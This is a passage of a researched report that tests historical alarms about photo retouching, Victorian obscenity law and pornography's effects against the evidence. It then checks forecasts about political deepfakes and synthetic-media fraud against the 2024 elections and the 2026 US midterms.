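Dominic Lopes and Habgood-Coote argue that viewers have always relied on more than the camera. Habgood-Coote compares a recording to an instrument such as a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, without being able to name any of them. Someone who believes a news photograph relies on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures in which cheats are punished. He thinks deepfakes change video only by degree, because they add to cheating that already existed. On this point he is closer to Fallis than to Rini.

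The 2% in the calculation is the chance that a convincing fake appears *somewhere*, which depends on the technology. The chance that a newspaper publishes one depends on norms, and may still be 0.1% at a newspaper that fires fakers. A viewer who sees the video there can still conclude that the mayor is probably guilty.

Habgood-Coote thinks the illustrated American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps the best historical model of a world full of deepfakes. If the pessimists were right, he argues, readers would have become sceptical of newspaper photographs in general. Instead, photographers argued among themselves and produced photojournalism. The example is good evidence that norms can be built under bad conditions, but weaker evidence that trust survived, because the readers Tucher describes had little trust in news photographs to lose, and no one surveyed them.

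Harris takes a similar position in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* but is more open about its weakness. He writes that footage from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while the same footage from an anonymous account is weak evidence, however realistic it looks. Relying on the source works only if people trust the right ones. Some viewers refused to believe the Moon landing even though reputable broadcasters showed it, and people who want to believe a video may overlook obvious signs of crude editing.

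Norms also need someone who can enforce them. The *Los Angeles Times* could fire its photographer in 2003, but an anonymous user can simply open another account. Norms don't help when the publisher is the forger, either. Stalin's retouchers removed his colleagues one by one from a 1926 group portrait until only Stalin was left, and the Soviet press had no rival editors to expose them. Butler's supporters in Maryland printed their own tabloid, so they did not need an editor's approval.

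Relying on gatekeepers has another drawback, which Rini mentions in a footnote. Phone videos of police violence against Black Americans persuaded people who would not have taken the victims' word. If a video is only as credible as its publisher, a bystander with no reputation loses most of that power to persuade, while a police department loses much less. Habgood-Coote and Harris could reply that newspapers can verify and vouch for a bystander's video, but the bystander would first have to interest a newspaper.

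Newspapers and courts thus avoided the predicted collapse of trust in photographs by relying on professional rules and sworn witnesses, respectively. The record from before the internet contains very little evidence about pictures that reach viewers without an editor, because most pictures then could reach a large audience only through one.

### Retouched bodies and warning labels

Outside the news, retouching never became a disgrace. A portrait photographer wrote in 1897 that if a customer of sixty wished to look thirty, the best picture was the one that came closest to thirty. Modern critics worry about the people who look at such pictures, especially young women who compare themselves with bodies that nobody has. Several governments have responded with labels on retouched pictures.

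Since October 2017 French law has required the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs edited to make a model's figure thinner or fuller. Advertisers who leave them off can face a fine of €37,500, or up to 30% of what they spent on the advertisement. The French rule does not cover smoothed skin or altered hair. Norway's rule, in force since July 2022, covers changes to skin as well as to body shape and size, and it applies to influencers' paid posts.

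Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia began testing such labels before either law existed. In an experiment published in 2012, Amy Slater, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed 102 female students fashion spreads with no label, a general warning that the pictures had been altered, or a warning that named the alterations. Women who saw either warning were less dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than women who saw none. The same group did not reproduce this benefit in two experiments reported a year later, with 120 and 114 students. Fashion advertisements made women less satisfied with their bodies, and labels did not prevent it. Detailed labels sometimes made things worse for women who tended to compare their looks with other people's. In 2017 Tiggemann and other colleagues tested 320 students. Those who saw thin models felt worse about their bodies than those who saw only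 products, and adding a label again made no significant difference.

The larger and later experiments deserve more weight, and their result is not surprising. A label corrects a false belief, but most young women already know that advertisers retouch photographs, and a woman can know that a waist has been retouched and still wish for one like it. Because this harm does not depend on deception, labelling the picture does not remove it.

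The experiments are limited because they used students, in a single session, and measured how they felt minutes later. They also tested only how labels affect the people who read them, whereas a law requiring labels may change what advertisers do. On the day the French rule took effect, the picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting commercial photographs in which someone had altered a model's body shape.

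## Mass-printed erotica: effects on readers and on the people depicted

Legislators wrote the rules on retouched pictures to protect viewers, and obscenity law had the same purpose for more than a century. Campaigners, judges and politicians feared what erotic books and prints did to readers, especially young ones. Lawmakers began to write rules to protect the people in erotic pictures only in the late 1970s. Those who raised the alarm therefore predicted that erotica would corrupt its readers and lead them into sexual crime, a claim researchers have since tested at length, but they said almost nothing about the harm done in making the pictures.

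### Holywell Street and the Act of 1857

In the 1830s several dozen London shops, many of them in Holywell Street near the Strand, sold erotic novels, bawdy song books, nude prints and cheap medical manuals. Dealers also sold at country fairs and posted catalogues to customers. The government left prosecutions to private citizens, and most came from the Society for the Suppression of Vice, which middle-class Anglicans had founded in 1802.

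In July 1857 Lord Campbell, the Lord Chief Justice, read the House of Lords a letter from the Society's secretary (recorded in Hansard, the official record of debates). In 55 years the Society had brought 159 prosecutions and lost only five, and prison terms averaged about eight months. The trade survived because families kept the shops open while the owner was in prison. In 1845 two dealers lost more than 27,000 prints between them, but both had built up large stocks again within two years. By the secretary's own count, the number of shops fell by about two thirds before Parliament acted, from 57 in about 1834 to between 18 and 20 in 1857. Sales by post probably made up some of the difference.

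Campbell had tried William Dugdale, the best known of the dealers, that May. According to Watson, a historian of pornography, Campbell told the Lords two days later about the open sale of a "poison more deadly than prussic acid". His bill, which borrowed from the law on gaming houses, would let the police search a dealer's premises on a magistrate's warrant and seize his stock, so that a conviction would no longer leave the business intact.

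Hansard reports that at the second reading of Campbell's bill, Lord Brougham asked how he would define an obscene publication. Campbell replied that he meant only works "written for the single purpose of corrupting the morals of youth". Lord Lyndhurst, a former Lord Chancellor, objected that two people could understand "obscene" quite differently. He imagined an informer seizing a print of Correggio's *Jupiter and Antiope*, when the original hung in the Louvre opposite a seat where "ladies of the first rank" came to study it. The criticism so surprised Campbell that he told the Lords he had decided to drop the bill, until others pressed him to continue. At the third reading, Lord Wensleydale said he had thought the problem was small, because he could not remember a single such case in his 28 years as a judge.

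According to Hansard, Lyndhurst had meanwhile drafted safeguards, and the Commons later added a right of appeal and a requirement for evidence of an actual sale. Parliament passed the bill as *An Act for more effectually preventing the Sale of Obscene Books*, which became known as the Obscene Publications Act 1857. It let magistrates order the destruction of obscene goods that a dealer kept for sale, but it did not define "obscene" or set prison terms. The ruinous sentences that The Public Domain Review associates with the Act came under the older common-law offence, which already carried up to two years in prison.

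The police raided Holywell Street through the following autumn and winter. Magistrates ordered the destruction of erotic novels and of medical manuals that had been sold openly for decades. One bookseller, William Winn, complained that the police had seized a manual called *The Silent Friend*, returned it as unobjectionable, and then seized it again. According to Hansard, Campbell compared the "siege of Holywell Street" to the siege of Delhi and reported that the street was now in the quiet possession of the law. Within a few years, though, new dealers were doing a booming trade in explicit photographs.

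### How the law's reach grew

In 1867 the authorities in Wolverhampton charged Henry Scott with selling *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet that claimed to expose the questions Catholic priests asked women. Scott meant to attack the Catholic Church, but in *R. v. Hicklin* (1868) Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn of the Queen's Bench held that his purpose did not matter. The test was whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt" impressionable people who might get hold of it.

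The Hicklin test judged every book by its effect on the most impressionable reader, so a passage that a doctor could read without harm counted as obscene if a schoolboy might buy it. Watson describes how British officials later used the test and the Act to destroy Havelock Ellis's study of homosexuality, and applied them to novels by D. H. Lawrence and James Joyce.

In the United States, Congress passed the Comstock Act in 1873 at the urging of Anthony Comstock, who later had the New York photographer arrested. It banned the mailing of obscene material, contraceptives, and any information on how to obtain or use contraceptives. American courts adopted the Hicklin test, and Comstock used it against birth-control advice as well as erotica. In 1876 a court fined Edward Bliss Foote, a New York physician, for mailing a pamphlet that discussed contraception. In 1915 Comstock arrested William Sanger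 for handing an undercover agent a birth-control pamphlet by his wife, Margaret, and Sanger went to jail for 30 days. Congress did not remove contraception from the statute until 1971.

The ban is the clearest support in the record for the panic account's forecast that laws passed in alarm will be broad and miss the real injury. Women who needed to avoid a dangerous pregnancy lost access to advice, and it is hard to name a reader the ban protected.

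The largest Victorian seizure of erotic photographs came in 1874, when the London police raided the photographer Henry Hayler. Later accounts give the total as 130,248 photographs. The British Journal of Photography's *Mr. Henry Hayler*, published a month after the raid, gives no total but calls it the largest seizure of its kind ever made. The article praises the lighting, mentions the furniture Hayler had commissioned for the scenes, and questions whether the police had any right to take pictures that nobody had accused him of offering for sale. Hayler had already left the country, so the question was unlikely to reach court.

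### Whether 1857 was a panic at all

Historians have often described the 1850s as a time of moral panic about print and sex that set new standards of public decency. Campbell's language and the speed of events fit this description. Parliament passed the Act within four months of Campbell's speech about poison, and the raids had ended by the spring of 1858.

But there was no consensus, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda later listed among their criteria for a moral panic. Several of the country's most senior lawyers opposed the bill as Campbell first wrote it. In 1856 the police and an agent of the Society had searched Dugdale's house without a warrant. Dugdale sued and won, and the public gallery roared with laughter at the titles seized as obscene. The Society had already secured clauses in Acts of 1824, 1838 and 1839 by lobbying, but it struggled to find members, partly because people disliked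 its habit of paying young men to trap shopkeepers. Katherine Mullin, a literary historian, argues that the "Victorian morality" people see in the 1857 Act and the Hicklin test is largely a fantasy of later, modernist writers.

The evidence favours the sceptics. A small pressure group had wanted these powers for decades, and in 1857 it found a judge with a seat in Parliament who agreed. Others then tried to use the new law for their own ends. *The Lancet* urged the Society to prosecute the sellers of popular manuals on sexual disease, many of whom competed with the journal's readers for patients. Although 1857 may appear in lists of past panics, it is an example of successful lobbying and only weak evidence of how worried the public was. The law's passage, Campbell's horror and the laughter in court are not evidence of whether erotica harmed anyone.

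### The retreat from obscenity law

The Hicklin test lasted nearly a century, until the US Supreme Court rejected it in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Obscenity still had no constitutional protection, but judges now had to consider how the whole work would affect an average person, rather than condemn it for a few passages that might affect the most susceptible. American publishers could soon legally sell *Fanny Hill* and Henry Miller's *Tropic of Cancer*, as the economist Todd Kendall (2006) recounts in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*.

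In *Miller v. California* (1973) the Court set the test that still applies. A work is obscene only if three things are true:

- the average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex
- it shows sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way
- taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value

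Britain kept Cockburn's wording but narrowed how it applied. Lord Birkett, moving the second reading of the Obscene Publications Bill in June 1959, said it was meant to protect literature and strengthen the law against pornography (Hansard, 1959). Under the Act, juries had to consider the whole work and its likely readers, and publishers could argue that publication served the public good through science, literature, art or learning. In 1960 a jury acquitted Penguin Books over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

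Denmark went much further, legalising written pornography in 1967 and pornographic pictures in 1969. Explicit magazines had already been on sale in Copenhagen for a few years, which is why some writers, including Kendall, date legalisation to 1965.

### Did erotica breed sex crime?

Campbell's prediction that such works would corrupt the young was too vague to check. Twentieth-century critics made it more specific by arguing that pornography leads men to commit sexual crimes, and Denmark's reform gave researchers a chance to test that claim.

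Danish police figures did not show the predicted rise. Esses (1985), in *Field Data on Availability of Pornography and Incidence of Sex Crime*, notes that reported sex crime was fairly stable between 1948 and 1966 and then fell sharply until 1970. The Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky published the main analysis in the early 1970s, after working on the question for a US government commission. Popular accounts soon turned his results into a claim that pornography prevents sex crime. Critics replied that the fall was only apparent, because Denmark had decriminalized some acts or people had stopped reporting them.

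Kutchinsky (1992) answered both objections in *The Politics of Pornography Research*. He had left out every section of the criminal code that the Danish parliament amended in the period, so no act in his figures had ceased to be a crime. He said that critics who pointed to changes in reporting were repeating his own hypothesis. He had concluded that people were less inclined to report minor offences, and that this explained the fall in every category except peeping and physical sexual offences against children. He never claimed that rape had fallen, and Danish rape rates neither rose nor fell in the years when pornography became easy to buy.

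His strongest evidence came from West Germany, which legalised pornography in 1973. The reported rape rate stayed near 11 per 100,000 people from 1959 to 1983, then dropped to 8.0 by 1989. Between 1971 and 1989, rapes by strangers fell by 38% and group rapes by 57%. Victims are especially likely to report these attacks, so a growing reluctance to go to the police is unlikely to explain the declines.

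The Australian psychologist John Court had reached the opposite conclusion by comparing countries. He listed places where pornography had become freely available and showed that reported rape had risen steeply in all of them between 1964 and 1974. Kutchinsky checked the official statistics and found that Court had given Copenhagen's 1974 rate as 16.32 per 100,000, when it was actually 8.51.

| Place | Pornography controls | Change in reported rape rate, 1964–1974 |
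|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Removed | −4% |
| Denmark | Removed | +4% |
| Sweden | Removed | +8% |
| Queensland | Strict | +23% |
| South Africa | Strict | +28% |
| Singapore | Strict | +69% |

The last three figures are Court's own and call for some caution, given his error over Copenhagen. Six places are too few to show that censorship causes rape, but the table does remove the evidence Court offered for the opposite.

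National crime figures can rule out a large effect of pornography on rape but not a small one. Between 1964 and 1984, reported rape in Denmark and Sweden eventually rose by 50 to 60%, while non-sexual violence rose by 165% in Denmark and almost 200% in Sweden. A 5% rise or fall in rapes caused by pornography would be undetectable among changes of that size. Kutchinsky attributes the later Swedish rise to victims' growing willingness to report rapes by partners and acquaintances. That is plausible, since the whole increase after 1975 was in completed indoor rapes, but he had no Swedish victim survey to confirm it. In a US victim survey, rape fell by 35% between 1974 and 1988, even though reports to the police rose until 1980.

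Kendall tried to improve on these national comparisons by looking at individual American states. Home internet access in the United States rose from 29% of households in 1998 to 60% in 2003, but faster in some states than in others. If pornography causes rape, rape should have risen more, or fallen less, in the states that went online fastest. Kendall adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as alcohol consumption, unemployment, policing and the age of the population. He found that a rise of ten percentage points in internet access was associated with a fall of about 7.3% in reported rape. Applied to the 93,433 rapes that American police recorded in 2003, that would be some 6,800 fewer a year. (His own rough figure of 9,300 is too high for a 7.3% effect.) He saw no similar change in other crimes, and the fall was concentrated among offenders aged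 15 to 19, who had found pornography hardest to obtain before the internet.

Kendall's design is cleverer than the Danish one, but he measured internet access rather than pornography use, and he admits that he cannot separate the effect of pornography from that of everything else online. Part of his result is also fragile, because when he divided the states into three groups by the ratio of young men to young women, internet access was associated with less rape only in the group with the highest ratio. In the other two groups, the estimates pointed the other way, though neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. American surveys suggest that victims leave 58% of rapes unreported and that those rapes more often involve acquaintances, so his finding may not apply to them.

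### What studies of individuals add

A national rate of sexual violence can stay level while pornography makes a few men more dangerous and others less so. Researchers have to study individuals to find out whether this happens.

In the experiments, which mostly date from the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to see either pornography or something else. Random assignment is the best way to tell cause from coincidence. But researchers cannot ethically measure sexual violence itself in an experiment, so they measured attitudes, intentions or non-sexual aggression minutes later. Kendall adds that a man in a laboratory cannot use pornography as he would at home, so the experiments cannot show whether it works as a substitute for sex.

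Surveys can ask about real behaviour over years, but they rely on men to report it honestly. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) pooled 22 such studies from seven countries in *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression*. People who used more pornography were more likely to have been sexually aggressive, and the link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. The correlation was 0.28, according to *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts*. Differences in pornography use therefore statistically account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the differences in sexual aggression, and even that share may not be causal.

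*Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (Ferguson and Hartley, 2020) combined experiments, surveys and national crime figures. It found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and a weak link for violent pornography. Better designed studies tended to find weaker links, while studies that cited only research on one side tended to find stronger ones. A press release from UTSA (2020), Hartley's university, said the findings suggested "no connection" between pornography and sexual violence, a stronger claim than the paper made about violent pornography.

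The two reviews differ partly because Wright and colleagues included all kinds of pornography in their main estimate, although they too suspected that violent content made matters worse. The reviewers also disagree about how much to trust the studies. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (Dowling and Doherty, 2025) reports that when Ferguson and Hartley corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the link for violent pornography fell just below the minimum size they had decided was worth attention.

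Neither review settles which comes first, since men who are already hostile to women may seek out violent pornography, which would produce the same correlation. Studies that follow people over time help, but summaries of them conflict. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* (Saqib and Davidson, 2023) reports that Wright and colleagues found a weaker link in such studies than in one-off surveys, whereas the German paper that gives the correlation of 0.28 says the difference was not significant. Both can be true if the difference was small. In two groups of Croatian teenage boys followed over time, pornography use did not predict sexual aggression, even among those at high risk. *Testing the Confluence Model* describes this result as hard to reconcile with a causal role for pornography.

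Dowling and Doherty also surveyed almost 2,000 heterosexual Australian men aged 20 to 45. To make sure the viewing came before the violence, they asked about pornography viewed more than a year earlier and sexual violence committed within the past year. Viewing pornography in general made no difference to the risk. Men who had watched violent pornography were more than twice as likely to have committed sexual violence, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between the men, leaving a small increase in risk among those who watched violent material more often. A detached attitude to sex and hostility towards women accounted for a little under half of that increase. Among men who had already committed sexual violence before the past year, those attitudes explained none of it.

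About four fifths of Australian men have viewed pornography, so those who never have are probably unusual in other ways. This makes comparing viewers with non-viewers a weak way to measure pornography's effects, and makes it more important to ask how often men watch and what they watch.

By this report's definitions, the prediction that erotica in general causes sex crime has "faded". Most men in rich countries now have access to more pornography than Dugdale could have stocked, and nobody has found the predicted rise in sex crime. A narrower claim may still be true: heavy use of violent pornography slightly raises the risk that some men will commit sex crimes. The best current estimates of this effect are small, and no study design used so far can separate it from the possibility that already dangerous men prefer violent pornography.

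### From the reader to the person in the picture

The Lords' debates of 1857 focused on readers. At the second reading, peers spoke about corrupted youth, paid informers, great art and police powers. At the third reading, on 13 July, Lyndhurst worried about officers searching "even the beds in which women are lying", and Campbell hoped that Holywell Street would one day be a road down which "any modest woman might pass". They mentioned women as sleeping householders and passers-by, but no speaker that day mentioned anyone who had posed for a picture.

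The technology of the time partly excuses this omission. The Society's inventory of the 1845 seizures lists prints, copper plates, lithographic stones and type, and an engraver could draw a nude without a model. Each of Hayler's photographs had needed a person in front of the camera, so by 1874 the omission was harder to defend. The *British Journal of Photography* mentioned the models only to correct the police, who had mistaken one of them for Hayler's wife. Nobody seems to have asked how old the models were or whether anyone had forced them. The age of consent in England was then twelve, and the country had no specific offence of taking an indecent photograph of a child until 1978.

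Obscenity law sometimes helped the people in the pictures by accident, since destroying a photographer's stock stops its sale. But a court that asked only about the effect on viewers could try a film without learning how it had been made. *Deep Throat*, the first pornographic film to reach a mainstream American audience, led to obscenity prosecutions of people who had produced and acted in it. Its star, Linda Boreman, who performed as Linda Lovelace, wrote in 1980 that her husband had beaten and threatened her into performing, but a jury did not need to know this to decide whether the film offended community standards.

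Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 made it an offence to take, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child under 16. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that such a picture would deprave anybody, because the offence depended on who was in it.

The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan shop selling sexual material, had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys masturbating. The jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a separate New York law that protected children and did not require obscenity. The split verdict shows that a test based on the viewer could miss harm to the children depicted. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction unanimously. It held that the films were a permanent record of the children's abuse, that each new sale added to the injury, and that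 sales gave producers a reason to abuse more children. Artistic merit made no difference, because the child suffers the same abuse either way.

The change of purpose also extended the law's reach. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Court had ruled that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, because the government had no business controlling his thoughts. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let states punish the private possession of child abuse images, because the aim was to protect the children rather than to control the owner's thoughts.

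Adults who appeared in pornography got less legal protection than children did. In 1984 Indianapolis passed an ordinance, based on the work of the feminists Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon, that let women sue over pornography. One part let anyone coerced into performing sue, and others targeted sales of material that showed women as subordinate. A federal appeals court struck the ordinance down in 1985 because it punished a point of view. The performers' claim was lost too, because the drafters had tied it to a theory about how pornography affects viewers, though the judges remarked that a narrower rule on coercion might have been constitutional.

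Economists and psychologists were also slow to change focus. Kendall mentions that producers may abuse performers, but he sets the point aside because far more people watch pornography than make it. That choice is reasonable for explaining national rape figures, but as a guide to harm it repeats the mistake of 1857, because a few people can suffer very serious injuries that never show up in those figures. Nobody in the early campaigns predicted the abuse of performers clearly enough for a forecaster to score the prediction, so it is easy to leave out of a list of past alarms.

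The law that replaced obscenity is also limited, because if the crime lies in the abuse of a real child, it may not cover a picture made without one. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors, partly for this reason. It left in place the ban on altered photographs of identifiable children, noting that those pictures affected real children's interests. Britain had taken a different route in 1994, when Parliament extended the 1978 Act to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs however they were made. Parliament was targeting the computer composites of the early 1990s, but the amendment already covered realistic AI-made abuse images when they appeared three decades later.

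## Forecasts of political deception and fraud by synthetic media, checked against events

Some of the best-known forecasts about synthetic media are as hard to check as Lord Campbell's warning about erotic books. Others named an event or a date, so readers can now check them. The political forecasts among these have mostly failed so far. A forecast of fraud, made almost in passing, came true the following year.

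### What forecasters said would happen

Aviv Ovadya, an American technologist, had tried to warn technology companies about false news shortly before the 2016 election. In February 2018 he told BuzzFeed News what he expected over the next two decades (Warzel, 2018, *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*). He forecast an "infocalypse" in which anyone could make it appear that anything had happened. A fake clip of a leader declaring nuclear war might provoke an enemy into striking back. He thought it inevitable that software would write believable messages that seemed to come from the target's own friends. People overwhelmed by fakes might stop following the news, which he called "reality apathy". That spring, *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (Ovadya, 2018) added the scenario of a phone call in a spouse's voice asking for a bank password.

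Justin Hendrix, who ran the NYC Media Lab, told Warzel to expect hobbyists making realistic fakes for profit within two to four years. He thought "a couple of big hoaxes" would be enough to convince the public that nothing was real.

In May 2018 the journalist Franklin Foer published an article that appeared in print as The Atlantic's *Reality's End* (2018). He began with pornographic face-swaps, which already existed, and predicted that fake video would destroy faith in "our strongest remaining tether to the idea of common reality" (quoted in ArtsJournal's *Video Can Now Be Convincingly Faked*). He also predicted that people in the news would exploit viewers' new doubts, which is easier to check (quoted in Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs*). In October Senator Ben Sasse, in The Washington Post's *This New Technology Could Send American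 Politics Into a Tailspin* (2018), described a scenario set two years ahead and reported that intelligence officials saw a "perfect storm" coming.

Warnings about the 2024 elections began the year before. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Reuters in May 2023 that voters would find it very difficult to tell real from fake, and that something might "drop right before the election" too late for anyone to remove it. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. That March the director of the FBI said that generative AI made it easier for foreign adversaries to interfere (Swenson and Chan 2024, *AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide*).

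| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadya, 2018: a faked clip of a leader provokes retaliation | About 2038 | No known case |
| Ovadya, 2018: a cloned voice tricks someone out of money | No date | Happened in 2019 and again since |
| Hendrix, 2018: big hoaxes convince the public that nothing is real | 2020 to 2022 | Hoaxes came, general disbelief did not |
| Foer, 2018: fake video destroys faith in a common reality | No date | Too vague to settle |
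| Sasse, 2018: deepfakes throw American politics into disorder | 2020 | Did not happen on time |
| West, 2023: late fakes confuse voters | November 2024 | Fakes circulated, with no measured effect on the result |
| Europol, 2022: up to 90% of online content is synthetic | 2026 | Nobody has counted all content; AI writes roughly half of new articles |

None of these forecasters gave a probability, and vague forecasts are easy to declare fulfilled. In May 2020 BuzzFeed, which had interviewed Ovadya, published *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing*, although the deepfakes that people feared before that year's presidential election never became a serious problem.

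The event closest to Ovadya's war scenario was a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender. It reached social media and Ukrainian news sites, but journalists and officials soon exposed it. *DeepFake the menace* describes both this episode and an AI-made picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in May 2023. After the picture appeared, the S&P 500 share index fell 0.26% within minutes, though a drop of that size can also happen without a hoax.

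### Two statistics that began as forecasts

The British government's figure of 8,000,000 deepfakes shared in 2025 began as a projection. Its page *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* said that this many "will be shared in 2025", but cited no source and explained no method. The page dates from February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes 'greatest challenge of the online age'*. In February 2026 the government said in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that an estimated 8,000,000 had been shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Another page on its website says without qualification that around eight million "were shared".

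The 500,000 figure was also a forecast. DeepMedia, which develops detection tools, estimated in May 2023 that people would share about that many video and voice deepfakes on social media that year, according to a Reuters story that the Inquirer reprinted as *Deepfaking it* (2023). Doubling 500,000 every six months for two years gives exactly eight million, so someone may have applied a rule of thumb, though that is a guess.

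In a December 2025 article published by Fortune (2025), Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, attributed the eight million to the security firm DeepStrike and said annual growth was nearing 900%. These figures contradict each other. Going from 500,000 to eight million in two years means quadrupling each year, or 300% annual growth. At 900% a year, the total would have reached 50 million. Deepfakes have almost certainly become much more common, but the eight million figure is not evidence of how much.

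The claim about online content has a similar history. Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote in *Facing reality?* (2022) that experts estimated as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The headline on Harrison's article, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*, left out "as much as" and "may". Writers usually trace the estimate to Nina Schick, whose book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020) used Ovadya's word "infocalypse" in its title.

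Nobody specified whether the 90% was a share of items, hours of video or what people view. Europol counted anything "generated or manipulated" with AI, which could include a holiday photograph that a phone had sharpened automatically. It expected most synthetic media to be made for games, services and other harmless purposes, so even a correct forecast would not have shown that people were being deceived.

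The best available check covers only text. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) cites the Europol report alongside two studies by the marketing firm Graphite. One found that AI wrote as many online articles as people did, and the other found that it wrote more. Either result is a large change in a few years, but well short of nine in ten. The predicted date has also moved later. In late 2025, Elon Musk predicted that most of what people consume would be AI-made in "five or six years, maybe sooner", according to Gizmodo's *2025 Was the Year I Couldn't Believe My Eyes*.

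### What reviewers found after the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University made the most detailed check of the 2024 warnings in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were trying to improve their material rather than mislead anyone.

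Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using an actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. In India, someone made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" from a genuine recording. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-made content among the false claims it documented about the US election.

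Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own forecast that there would be no flood of AI misinformation. Their sample includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133 entries, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a low count could mean missing entries. Their cost comparison works well for a single fake but less well for ten thousand, although they would reply that getting people to watch ten thousand fakes is the hard part.

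Schneier on Security's *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (2024) also concluded that the feared "death of truth" had not arrived, or at least not because of AI. It found no sign that a robocall in a cloned Biden voice had made much difference to New Hampshire's primary. It said it was unclear whether the fake audio that went viral days before Slovakia's 2023 election had any effect. The Slovak case comes closest to what West feared, and no one can rule out that it moved some votes.

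The security company Recorded Future (2024) collected 82 deepfakes of public figures from 38 countries and sorted them by origin, target and purpose. Such a collection shows what people made, but to learn how the deepfakes affected an election, researchers would also need to know how people would have voted without them.

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. It covers 231 deepfakes from around the 2024 US election and shows that new ones clustered near conventions, debates and other campaign events. However, 149 of the 231 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August. The Democratic convention opened on 19 August, but xAI had also just given paying users of X an image generator with few restrictions, which may explain the burst better than the political calendar does.

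The good outcome probably came partly from caution among people who might have made the fakes. *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of influencers, political consultants and other creators, found that they mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is right, part of the harm in 2024 counts as "absorbed" rather than "faded", and it could return wherever a campaign stops fearing those penalties.

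### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns became much more willing to use AI-generated ads. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting them in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The 2024 total was therefore at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads.

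Spending on AI-generated political ads rose quickly towards polling day. In early October, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) described many ads that did not mention AI. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors campaign advertising, had counted 220 ads. More than 70% of those videos carried no disclosure of AI use (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while at the other extreme one video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave.

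An unlabelled political deepfake is not always illegal, because state laws differ widely. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), most state laws on political deepfakes require disclosure but don't restrict the deepfakes themselves. Disclosure rules are a weak control even when campaigns obey them, as Senator Tydings found in 1950 when his opponents labelled a faked photograph "composite" in small type.

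These counts cover money and labels, not effects on votes. The earlier research that Simon and Altay collected found that campaign advertising has close to no effect on Americans' choices in general elections, so the sensible starting assumption is that AI-made ads had little effect too. But that research mostly covered conventional ads. An ad that shows an opponent saying invented words might work differently, which researchers could test by showing voters the same attack with and without the fake. The midterms do refute one claim from 2024, that politicians would avoid AI for fear of embarrassment.

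Britain has seen more political fakes as well. In a poll reported in the *Independent* in May (Cooke 2026), about one person in three said they had seen a political deepfake, and 16% said they had seen more than five. Such polls measure suspicion as much as exposure, because some respondents will have taken genuine clips for fakes and others will have seen fakes without noticing. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found a network of accounts posting fake videos of the prime minister, Keir Starmer. One that showed him announcing a nationwide curfew drew 430,000 views on TikTok in October 2025.

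### The liar's dividend and trust in video

The liar's dividend is older than convincing deepfakes. In 2018 the researcher Renée DiResta pointed out to Warzel that Donald Trump had already denied that the voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape was his, saying somebody might have faked it. Foer's forecast that newsmakers would exploit viewers' doubts was therefore safe, because one already had. It is harder to tell whether such denials work.

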